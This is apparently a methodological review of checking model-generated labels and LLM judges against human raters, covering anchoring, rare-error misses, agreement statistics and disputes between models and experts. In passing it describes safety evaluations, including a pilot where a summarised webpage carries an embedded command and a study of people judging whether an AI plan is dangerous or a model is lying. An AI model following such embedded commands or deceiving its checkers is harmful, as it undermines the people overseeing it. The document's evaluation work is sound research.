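Some of the shift may be improvement, because people working alone overlook a lot. The old Duolingo labels that Gao and colleagues rechecked had low recall, even though their precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes. The model caught some of the missed cases, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which hints that the speaker is a vegetarian. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they can't tell useful reminders from deference. Either way, 0.79 does not measure how well the model agrees with people who judge independently.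 Experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers do, but the experiment did not test this.

Researchers still validate models by showing annotators the model's labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators reviewed a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 pieces of text and agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then tried blind labelling, but went back to showing the model's labels for the next 160 texts. Their agreement figure therefore measures how often annotators accepted the labels they were shown.

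### Help that hides the model's mistakes

The themes in the New York conversations are a matter of interpretation, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 questions with reference answers, drawn from eight datasets. The questions include whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous, whether a model is lying and whether a factual claim is right. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

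Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In a third version, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Accuracy of human answers | Unaided | Sonnet's candidates | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
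| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

The overall change in the top row combines two larger changes that nearly cancel out. Sonnet got 34.7% of the questions wrong. On these, human accuracy was 16.1 points lower with the candidates than without, which takes 5.6 points off the overall figure. On the questions that Sonnet got right, human accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the candidates, which adds 4.8 points. Overall accuracy therefore understates the harm to checking, because a checker's job is to catch the model's mistakes, and raters with the candidates corrected far fewer of them.

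Raters often missed the right answer even when it was on the screen. In the dataset about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer was Sonnet's top one.

Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons and do not claim that the help caused the drop. They also chose datasets that are difficult for models. Still, anchoring seems the most likely explanation, since the drop was about the same size for two models and two quite different kinds of help.

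### Trust without feedback

People worried about trusting automation too much before language models existed. Naito traces this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves people to monitor a system that usually works, a task they do badly.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with psychology students. The students answered two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

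When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of them in the fifth conversation, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In a second experiment without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

The students felt unsure about those final questions. In a third experiment, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to a final question that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. With feedback, the previously helpful assistant persuaded 67% of students and the previously unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

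People who spot-check labels are usually in the position of the students without feedback. Nobody tells them which of their approvals were mistakes, so a long run of approvals looks like evidence for the model whether or not the labels are right. However, spot-checkers usually see only a label, without a conversation defending it. In the third experiment, a bare statement of the answer persuaded 17% of students overall, compared with 42% for conversations. The figures for conversations therefore probably overstate how persuasive a plain label is, though they may be closer for a label that comes with a fluent rationale.

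### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The evidence comes mostly from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. In a classic experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. This *low-prevalence effect* also occurs among trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026).

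People may miss rare targets because they become less willing to report one when they seldom see any, or because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials among 60 people. They favour the second explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

The effect also appears in labelling. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms as the cases became rarer. In one of its studies, individual annotators missed more than half of the cases when those cases made up 10% of the items.

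This matters most when people check the unflagged transcripts in the running example for cases the model missed. Only 2.4% of these transcripts show the behaviour, so people are likely to miss cases too. A random sample of 1,600 contains about 39 real cases. If a reader misses 30% of them and finds 27, the researcher estimates the model's recall at 85% when it is really 80%.

It also means that a better model can make its checkers worse. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows mathematically that this can happen even if the checker is perfectly rational and never loses concentration. Suppose a share *q* of drafts contain an error. Finding an error takes κ minutes on average and repairing it takes *R* minutes, while an error that slips through costs *c* minutes later. If the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$, the checker minimises total time by reading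 each draft for

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger} \text{ minutes}, \quad\text{where}\quad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

and by not checking at all if *q* is below $q^\dagger$. With Lijo's illustrative values (κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600), $q^\dagger$ is 0.85%. If 11% of drafts contain an error, the checker spends 12.8 minutes on each and catches 92% of the errors. If a better model gets the share down to 2%, the checker spends 4.3 minutes and catches only 58%. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, so the better model saves time but the final work is no cleaner. Someone who simply counted the errors found would put the first model's error rate at 10.2%, which is nearly right, and the second's at 1.2%, which is far too low.

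Real checkers are not this calculating, and Lijo tested the model only on an AI reviewer. When the instructions gave the error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each report. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of reports, up from none.

### What people add

Even so, people catch errors that models do not. On 12.7% of all questions in Shi and colleagues' study, the unaided raters were right and Sonnet was wrong. If someone could always tell which of them to believe, accuracy would rise from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The two models' errors also overlapped more with each other than with people's errors. But it is hard to know when to believe the person. Shi and colleagues tried automatic rules based on confidence in 260 configurations, and even the best rule in each did slightly worse, on average, than relying on either the person or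 the model, whichever was more accurate overall.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail who catches which errors. One scientist and a team of Claude agents ran three experiments at a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays, to map how nanoparticles arrange themselves in thin films. A lead agent coordinated specialist agents for measurement, analysis, choosing the next position and reporting. Afterwards, the researchers used a model to read the complete transcripts and trace every correction.

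| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Scientist caught the error | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| Lead agent caught it | 47% | 41% | 48% |
| Specialist agents caught it | 33% | 51% | 34% |
| Scientist had introduced it | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| At least two participants involved | 61% | 68% | 59% |

The scientist wrote 16 to 19% of the messages, so these catches are not an unusually large share, but they often differed in kind from the agents' catches. For example, the lead agent had confirmed a minimum distance of 0.01 mm between measurements, but the scientist noticed on a plot that the positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. An agent then found the bug. The scientist also spotted fits to peaks that did not exist. The agents, which worked from code and logs, caught the scientist's slips, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor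 of ten.

These shares don't show what fraction of all errors people caught, because the audit can't include errors that everybody missed. They also come from a single scientist. A model read the transcripts to produce them, though a person who rechecked 21 of the correction histories accepted 18.

### Remedies

The simplest protection against anchoring is to collect blind labels first. Gao and colleagues revealed the model's answer only after the annotator had given one. The annotator's first answer can then be used to measure agreement, and comparing it with the model's can still alert people to labels they overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues' unaided group is good evidence that blind labelling makes a difference, and since the suggestions saved no time, hiding them probably has little downside. Shi and colleagues suggest the same order for harder judgements but did not test it. However,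 blind labelling can't be used to check a finished text, because nobody can judge a reference without seeing it, and it doesn't stop people from missing rare cases.

A team can measure the catch rate directly by mixing labels it knows are wrong in with the others and counting how many the checker notices. If the checker catches 24 of 40, the catch rate is 60%, with an exact interval of 43% to 75%. For the 6 errors in 200 at the start of this section, that interval puts the estimated error rate between 4% and 7%, before counting any other uncertainty.

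The planted errors have to be about as hard to notice as the model's own, which matters a great deal given the range of 8% to 75% across Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks. They also have to be rare. Adding 40 errors to 200 labels that already contain 10 would make about a fifth of the batch wrong, and the checker would probably catch a larger share than usual. Spreading the 40 over 2,000 labels would raise the error rate only from 5% to about 7%, but would require someone to read all 2,000.

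Planted errors may improve checking as well as measure it, if checkers learn which ones they missed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to reduce misses in visual search. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results, although practice may account for some of the gain. The benefit of a single warning may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that reminders need to be regular.

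A second reader helps if the two readers miss different errors. Two people who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent. Misses usually overlap, however, because some errors are hard for everyone. In visual search, having two people search together was one of the failed attempts to reduce misses. Readers who see the same model label are even less independent, as the rise in unanimous labels in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment shows.

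How the team combines the answers also matters. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, pooling more judgements reduced misses in almost every condition, but not where individuals already missed more than half of the cases. If each reader independently misses 55% of cases, a majority vote of nine readers misses 62%. If the team instead followed up every case that any reader flagged, it would miss only 17% with three such readers, but it would have more false alarms to sort out.

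Comparing the errors that two independent readers find also gives a rough estimate of the catch rate, without planting errors. If each finds 6 errors and 4 are the same, the second reader caught 4 of the first reader's 6, or two thirds. This suggests that the 6 errors each reader found are about two thirds of the total, which would be about 9. The estimated total is too low if there are errors that neither reader could spot.

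Access to source evidence makes errors easier to find. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which fact-checkers relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. In Lijo's model, halving the time it takes to find an error also halves the share of drafts that go out with one. However, the participants who reran the supplied example show that the evidence has to bear on the likely error. When a model labels transcripts, it can quote the passage that led it to flag one, so a checker can dismiss many false alarms in seconds. Unflagged transcripts have no such passage, so a checker still has to read them in full to find the cases the model missed.

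## How should agreement between human and model ratings be measured?

After people label a sample blind, researchers usually summarise how well the model's labels match theirs in one number. Raw agreement is a poor choice for rare behaviours. In the running example, the model's raw agreement is 89%, just below the 90% of a rater who always answers "no". Cohen's kappa correctly ranks the model higher, at 0.53 compared with 0.

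### When one label dominates

Kappa has a quirk of its own. It changes with how common the behaviour is, even if the rater is equally good throughout. In this table, the model always has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

| Transcripts that show the behaviour | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 89% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.12 |

As the behaviour gets rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa falls. On Landis and Koch's popular 1977 scale, the same rater's agreement would be "substantial" in the first row, "moderate" in the second and "slight" in the third. Researchers therefore can't compare kappas from datasets with different mixes of labels, and a fixed pass mark such as 0.6 makes little sense. The low kappa in the last row is still informative, because more than nine in ten of the model's flags would be false alarms.

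Kappa can be low even when two raters agree on almost every item. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether AI agents ask for permission before they act, which required deciding whether an agent's tool call (a command such as moving a file to the trash) carried out the intended action. Two people from the same lab independently labelled 200 calls. They agreed on whether the call was equivalent to the intended action for 97% of the calls, with a kappa of 0.69. They agreed on whether the call was correct for 95.5%, but with a kappa of only 0.17.

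The counts explain the gap. On correctness, one reviewer marked 197 calls correct and 3 uncertain, while the other marked 192 correct and 8 incorrect. They would both have said "correct" by luck on 0.985 × 0.96 = 94.6% of the calls, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.955 - 0.946}{1 - 0.946} \approx 0.17$$

Agreement could barely have exceeded chance, but the reviewers also really disagreed. One marked eight calls incorrect and the other marked none, so they agreed only on calls that both thought were fine. On equivalence, one used the label "not equivalent" nine times and the other eight, and six of those calls were the same. Pochampally does not treat correctness as a validated measure, and explains that the reviewers had different ideas about how it applies when an agent does something other than what was intended, such as a safer substitute.

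### Agreement on each label

A simple way to see this without going through the counts is to calculate agreement separately for each label:

$$\text{agreement on a label} = \frac{2 \times \text{items that both raters give the label}}{\text{uses by rater 1} + \text{uses by rater 2}}$$

If one of the raters is the truth, this is the same as F1.

| | Raw agreement | Kappa | Common label | Rare label |
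|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Running example, model and truth | 89% | 0.53 | 94% | 59% |
| Pochampally's reviewers, equivalence | 97% | 0.69 | 99% | 71% |
| Pochampally's reviewers, correctness | 95.5% | 0.17 | 98% | 0% |

A study should report these figures, with the counts behind them, for every label, especially the rare label it focuses on. When researchers compare a model with reference labels, precision and recall for each label are even better, because they show whether the model tends to apply a label wrongly or miss it.

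Pochampally's automated check wrongly rejected many tool calls, and correcting those errors changed one of the findings. The program accepted a call only if it matched the intended one exactly. The reviewers judged all 100 of the accepted calls in their sample to be equivalent to the intended ones, but they also judged 88 and 92 of the 100 rejected calls to be equivalent. The program had rejected most of these because of formatting. Under the strict rule, models that more often chose to act when asked for a judgement tended to be worse at carrying out the intended action, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across ten models. After Pochampally corrected the scores with the reviewers' labels, the correlation shrank to −0.24, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.04. The corrected scores can't establish a new ranking either, because the main test had only 14 to 18 reviewed calls per model.

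A judge can do even worse on the rare label. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, gave three small models 18 prompts in which the model has to work out which text counts as an instruction, for example when a webpage it is summarising contains a command. An LLM judge and Reynolds then labelled the 54 outputs. On safety risk they agreed 72.2% of the time, although a judge that gave the most common label every time would have scored 79.6%. Reynolds had given 11 outputs a risk label, and the judge matched none of them. (The kappa was still slightly positive, at 0.14. That is only possible because the judge gave at least four of the 11 some other unusual label.)

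A larger judge appeared to do much better on a different question, whether the output had completed the task. It agreed with Reynolds on 77.8% of outputs, the highest figure among the six set-ups. Giving the same answer every time would have produced 66.7% agreement. But the judge never used the label "partial success", which Reynolds had given to 11 outputs. It agreed with Reynolds on 42 of the other 43, so omitting the hardest category reduced its overall agreement only a little, but made its ratings useless for studying partly completed tasks.

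Reynolds's pilot shows how agreement figures can mislead, but it is weak evidence about how good LLM judges are today. The judges were small models run on a local machine, and the same person wrote the prompts, the expected answers and the human labels. The 54 outputs came from only 18 prompts. When Reynolds allowed for this by resampling prompts, the interval for the safety kappa ran from −0.09 to 0.33.

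### Scores instead of labels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. This is wrong for scores, where a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. *Weighted kappa* gives larger disagreements more weight, usually by squaring the gap:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the raters}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used weighted kappa to check an LLM judge that scored how much of a hidden formula a model had recovered, on five levels from nothing to the complete formula. Five experts scored 135 answers without seeing the judge's scores. The judge matched the experts' combined score exactly on 66.7% of the answers but was within one level on 98.5%, and the weighted kappa was 0.84.

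That means 90 exact matches, 43 answers that were one level off and 2 that were further off. If those two were two levels off, the average squared gap was (43 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 135, or 0.38. A kappa of 0.84 then implies that chance would have produced an average squared gap of about 2.4. That figure is large because Huang and colleagues deliberately spread the sample across the judge's scores. This is a sensible way to test a judge at every level, but it also raises kappa. If half the scores had been on one level and half on the next, chance would have produced an average squared gap of 0.5, and the same errors would have given a kappa of 0.24.

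Whether 0.84 is good enough also depends on how a study uses the scores. One-level errors have little effect on a model's average score if they go in both directions. But if a researcher counts only complete formulas as discoveries, a one-level error at the top of the scale makes a failure count as a success.

Many studies instead report a correlation, usually Pearson's *r*, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Neither Pearson's *r* nor a rank correlation changes if the judge adds half a point to every score, so a judge can correlate perfectly with human ratings while scoring everything too high.

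Correlation, the usual test, can be high even when a model judge's scores differ consistently from people's. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people is 0.95, but its kappa, a stricter test, is 0.45. They then tested 54 real judges on 1,994 answers that three people had also scored. Thirty-six of the judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but nine of those 36, or a quarter, had kappas below the range calculated for people.

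A constant shift between the judge's scores and people's scores is harmless if the study only compares groups or ranks systems, because it changes every score equally. It matters if the study reports an average score or the share of answers above a cut-off. Reporting the mean difference between the two sets of scores alongside the correlation would reveal the shift with almost no extra work.

Correlation also depends on how varied the items are. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of half a point. If the true scores have a standard deviation of one point, the judge's scores correlate with them at 0.89. If the true scores vary only half as much, the correlation falls to 0.71, although the judge is as accurate as before. A validation sample that mixes terrible answers with excellent ones will therefore overstate how well a judge will perform when it is used to compare good answers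 with slightly better ones.

### The human ceiling

None of these measures has a pass mark that suits every task, because some tasks are harder than others. Researchers therefore often compare how well the model agrees with people to how well people agree with each other, which they call the *human ceiling*. This comparison is useful but easy to get wrong.

Suppose that every rater, human or model, answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Two people will agree on 68% of the items (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). The majority vote of five people is right 94% of the time, because correct votes usually outnumber the errors, and the model agrees with that vote on 77% of the items. The model therefore appears nine points better than a person, although it is only as accurate as each of them.

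The comparison can also be biased against the model. If researchers compare each of three people with a majority that includes that person's own vote, each person will match it 84% of the time, while an equally good model will match it only 74% of the time.

Huang and colleagues compared their judge with the combined view of five experts, but compared the experts only with each other in pairs. For recovered formulas, the judge's kappa was 0.84, equal to the experts' average. For the scientific validity of proposed laws, the judge's kappa was 0.82 and the experts' ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. Huang and colleagues count this as within the human range, but since the comparison favours the judge, the judge is probably somewhat less reliable than a typical expert at rating validity.

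Han and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the judge's kappa with each person separately and then averaging. People's average kappa with each other was 0.80. Four judges scored high enough above people for Han and colleagues to call them "super-consistent", though the best reached only 0.81. (The human range comes from just three pairs of annotators, so its edges are rough.)

A judge can exceed the ceiling set by agreement between people because people make mistakes. In the example with 80% accuracy, a model that was always right would agree with each person on 80% of the items, whereas two people would agree with each other on 68%. But a model that predicted the majority answer could also exceed the ceiling, even where most people are wrong.

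### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the human ceiling into a formal test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same random items, usually 50 to 100 of them. It works as follows:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person set aside. For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores.
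2. Give the model a point for every item on which it matches the others at least as well as the person does. Give the person points in the same way. If they tie, both get a point.
3. Test whether the model's share of points is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin reflects the fact that models are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
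4. Repeat this for each person, and correct the significance tests for the fact that there are several. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The model and each person are compared with the same group, which excludes that person so that their own vote can't raise their agreement score.

Suppose that on 100 transcripts the model matches the other annotators better than the first annotator does on 12, worse on 15 and equally well on 73. Ties count for both, so the model scores 85 and the annotator 88. The difference of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.052. With a margin of 0.1, the one-sided p-value is 0.09 and the model does not beat this annotator. With a margin of 0.2, the p-value is below 0.001 and it does. So a pass means that the model is not much worse than a person, and the researcher's choice of margin determines how much worse is acceptable. The suggested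 margins also make the test most lenient when the annotators are experts, because experts cost more. This is uncomfortable if researchers hired experts because the task was difficult.

Rare labels also cause problems for this test. Suppose three perfect annotators label 100 transcripts, 10 of which show the behaviour. A rater who always says "no" ties with each annotator on 90 transcripts and loses on 10, a difference of 0.1. With the margin for experts, this rater beats all three annotators and passes the test without finding a single case. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for imbalanced labels, which anyone studying a rare behaviour should use.

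They applied the standard test to ten datasets and six models from 2024. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Those models are now old, but the variation within datasets is still instructive. On photographs of skin lesions, for example, models did well on colour but struggled with shape, so a pass on one question is weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

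Calderon and colleagues also report a case in which correlation and closeness rank two models in opposite order. On a set of summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with people's scores, compared with 0.12 for a small Mistral model. Yet the Mistral model was at least as close to the other raters as a randomly chosen person 62% of the time, and GPT-4o only 48%. They attribute this partly to imbalance in the scores. A model can stay close to people by giving the most common score nearly every time, while a model that recognises the better summaries may use the scale differently. Researchers who report only one of the two measures would pick the wrong model for some purposes.

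### Raters who label different items

The test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. Crowd workers join and leave during a project, and many public datasets don't record who gave which label. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of the 20 datasets they wanted to use did not meet this requirement. Their version of the test uses only the set of human labels for each item, regardless of who gave them.

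The procedure draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It then makes a copy in which the model's label replaces one of the three at random. For both versions it calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number of raters. Doing this several hundred times shows how much the difference between the two alphas varies by chance. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions,

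$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}} - \alpha_{\text{human}} + 0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{human}}) > 0$$

Disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the alpha of the mixed labels may fall to 0.56. The margin therefore shrinks as people agree more, instead of growing with their expertise. The rater who always says "no" fails this test against the three perfect annotators, because the margin is zero and alpha falls from 1 to about 0.47.

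Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With whichever prompt worked best for each model, they passed in 95, though picking the best of several attempts on the same items makes a pass by chance more likely. Results varied widely by task. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human labels had an alpha of 0.90 and even the best model lowered it to 0.61. For models that could pass, about 100 items were usually enough.

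The margin grows with human disagreement, so a model that labels at random starts to pass the test when the human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2, and always reporting alpha with the result.

A model can also pass the test for annotators as a whole but fail it for some groups of them. Omar and colleagues found that four models passed on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations when the test pooled all annotators. When they ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

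### Matching people and being right

Both tests measure how closely a model agrees with a group of people, and the whole group can be wrong. Suppose that half of the 5,000 real cases in the running example are so subtle that all the annotators and the model miss them. Everyone agrees apart from occasional slips, so kappa is close to 1 and the model can pass both tests, but the study reports that 5% of conversations show the behaviour when the true figure is 10%. A better model that found the subtle cases would disagree with all the annotators on them and fail the AltRA-Test. This scenario is plausible because people often miss rare cases.

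Omar and colleagues accept that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with people, but they reply that models that pass still tend to be accurate where accuracy can be checked. One of their datasets contains small photographs with known correct labels, which the average person labels correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. In simulations with 200 items, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed, compared with fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

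This is good evidence that the test can show whether a model is better or worse than the people it would replace. It is much weaker evidence for tasks on which most people make the same mistake, because people rarely misidentify the photographs. Omar and colleagues also simulated a bias shared by people and models, and worse models still rarely passed. But that result concerns only relative accuracy, so both the people and the model could still be badly wrong.

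How much the objection matters depends on what the labels are for. If a researcher wants to know whether readers find a text ironic or persuasive, readers' judgments are close to being the right answer, and a model that matches them is adequate. If the question is whether a chatbot gave false medical advice, the reference labels need to come from someone who has checked the facts, even if the model agrees closely with annotators who haven't.

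## When a human and a model disagree, which of them is wrong?

The answer depends on what could settle the dispute. If a person and a model get different results for a calculation, someone can redo it. If they disagree about whether a news report describes a protest, the definition in the codebook may settle the question, unless it is unclear for that case. If they disagree about which of two research plans is more promising, it may take years to find out which was right.

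### Disputes about a fact

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (models that can search the web and write and run code) on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Nearly all the answers are numbers that nobody could plausibly guess, so marking means comparing the agent's number with the specialist's.

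OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes one of the physicists, Suvrat Raju, on what followed. When the team investigated the apparent mistakes, the models, Astra in particular, kept responding that the experts' answers were wrong. The experts rechecked their calculations and in several cases found subtle errors. As they corrected these errors, Astra's score rose to 98% (49 out of 50).

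A score in the high eighties on 50 problems means 43 or 44 right, so five or six verdicts changed. If every change came from a corrected solution, at least one in ten of the experts' original answers was wrong.

The experts settled each case by redoing their own calculations, and used Astra's objections only to decide where to look. Tabarrok therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts. Astra's objections weren't always right, either, since it wrongly rejected two problems as impossible in a version of the test without web access.

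It seems unlikely that the experts simply gave in to a machine that sounded confident, the way many of the psychology students did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. To correct a calculation, an expert has to find the faulty step, which other physicists can then check.

Models also wrongly report errors in experts' work. In November 2026 an audit on Casey Handmer's website listed 872 alleged major errors that Claude Opus 5.5 had found in astrophysics papers. The audit was announced as covering 50,000 papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of them got only a shallow screen for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 claims came from 659 papers that the model examined in depth.

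Durrett is a computer scientist, so an astrophysicist colleague, Paul Torrey, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first entry on the list concerned a 2015 paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies relates to their mass. According to the audit, the paper's simulations matched observations only because it mixed different calibrations. Torrey thought the claim of a match was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it, so it was not an error. The audit's proposed correction, on the other hand, leaned heavily on one calibration, which astrophysicists generally avoid doing because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. (Torrey had co-written a paper criticising the original claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it.)

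This shows that the list contains false alarms, but not how many. Torrey checked only a few claims, and he chose them because he knew the papers. A random sample of 100 would be much more informative. If specialists upheld 60 of those, for example, the share of real errors among the 872 would probably lie between 50% and 70%.

Mathematics may suit this kind of checking better, because a flawed proof fails at a particular step, which a specialist can inspect. A claim such as "the simulations match the observations" is harder to refute, because it depends on how close a match has to be. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. This is encouraging, but with only five flags, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share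 that are real extends down to 48%, and nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

### Checking only the disputes

Chandra and colleagues rechecked problems that Astra seemed to have got wrong. This is the obvious place to look, but a review limited to disagreements is biased in the model's favour. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with a reference answer, and the truth is as follows:

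| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reference answer right | 75 | 8 |
| Reference answer wrong | 12 | 5 |

In the bottom right-hand cell, the model and the reference give the same wrong answer, so the marking program counts the model as right. Its initial score is therefore 75 + 5, or 80%. Experts then recheck the 20 disputed questions without error and correct 12 reference answers. The score rises to 92%, but the model's true accuracy is 87%.

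The score was seven points too low before the review and is five points too high after it. The review could only raise the score, because the experts did not check any answers already marked correct. If they had also reworked a random half of the 80 undisputed questions, they would have found two or three of the shared errors.

The size of this bias depends on how often both sides make the same mistake. When the answer is a number with several digits, two wrong answers usually match only if they have a common cause, such as a faulty formula in a paper that both sides relied on. An expert who had help from a model could also repeat its mistake, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of their experts used AI tools on their solutions. Even so, shared errors are probably rare among these 50 problems. They matter more for yes-or-no labels, because two raters who are both wrong always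 give the same answer.

In a larger review of this kind, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and sorted the apparent mistakes into three groups: *model errors*, where the model is wrong; *grader errors*, where the marking program or LLM judge rejects a correct answer; and *benchmark errors*, where the question or its reference answer is faulty. For example, one program gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity. On the three benchmarks that draw on public sources, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 apparent mistakes to the grader or the benchmark and four to the model.

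This is damning for the benchmarks, but the corrected scores may still be biased. On four of the six benchmarks, the auditors looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had got wrong in every attempt. One of these was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, where the model's score rose from 47% to 79%. The corrected score covers 116 of the 202 original questions. If the model had scored zero on the other 86, removing them alone would have raised its score to 82% (0.473 × 202 / 116). Dropping a broken question is reasonable, but any question where the model happened to match a faulty reference answer stayed in and still counts in its favour.

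The audit of the CritPt benchmark is more convincing. The auditors did not have the official solutions, so they derived their own for 56 of the 70 questions. They did not select these questions based on which ones GPT-5.6-Sol had got wrong. The model scored 83% against the auditors' solutions before anyone had repaired a question. The company Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32% for it on all 70 questions.

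### Disputes about a rule

When an answer depends on a codebook, no calculation can show whether the person or the model is right. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue against researchers' usual practice of treating the human label as correct and any departure from it as the model's error. A comparison with human labels can show how well a model reproduces them, but it can't show whether a disagreement arises because the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text has more than one defensible reading.

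One paper examined how often people and models struggle with the same texts. It took one yes-or-no label from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 random texts per study. Thirteen models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts. Three PhD students and 165 crowd workers labelled them too, using the same codebooks as the models. The students did not discuss hard cases or look anything up.

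All the models except one older, weaker one agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The crowd workers agreed with the students considerably less often than the models did. In studies where the students agreed less with each other, the models also agreed with them less. Texts that divided the students also tended to divide the models and the crowd workers.

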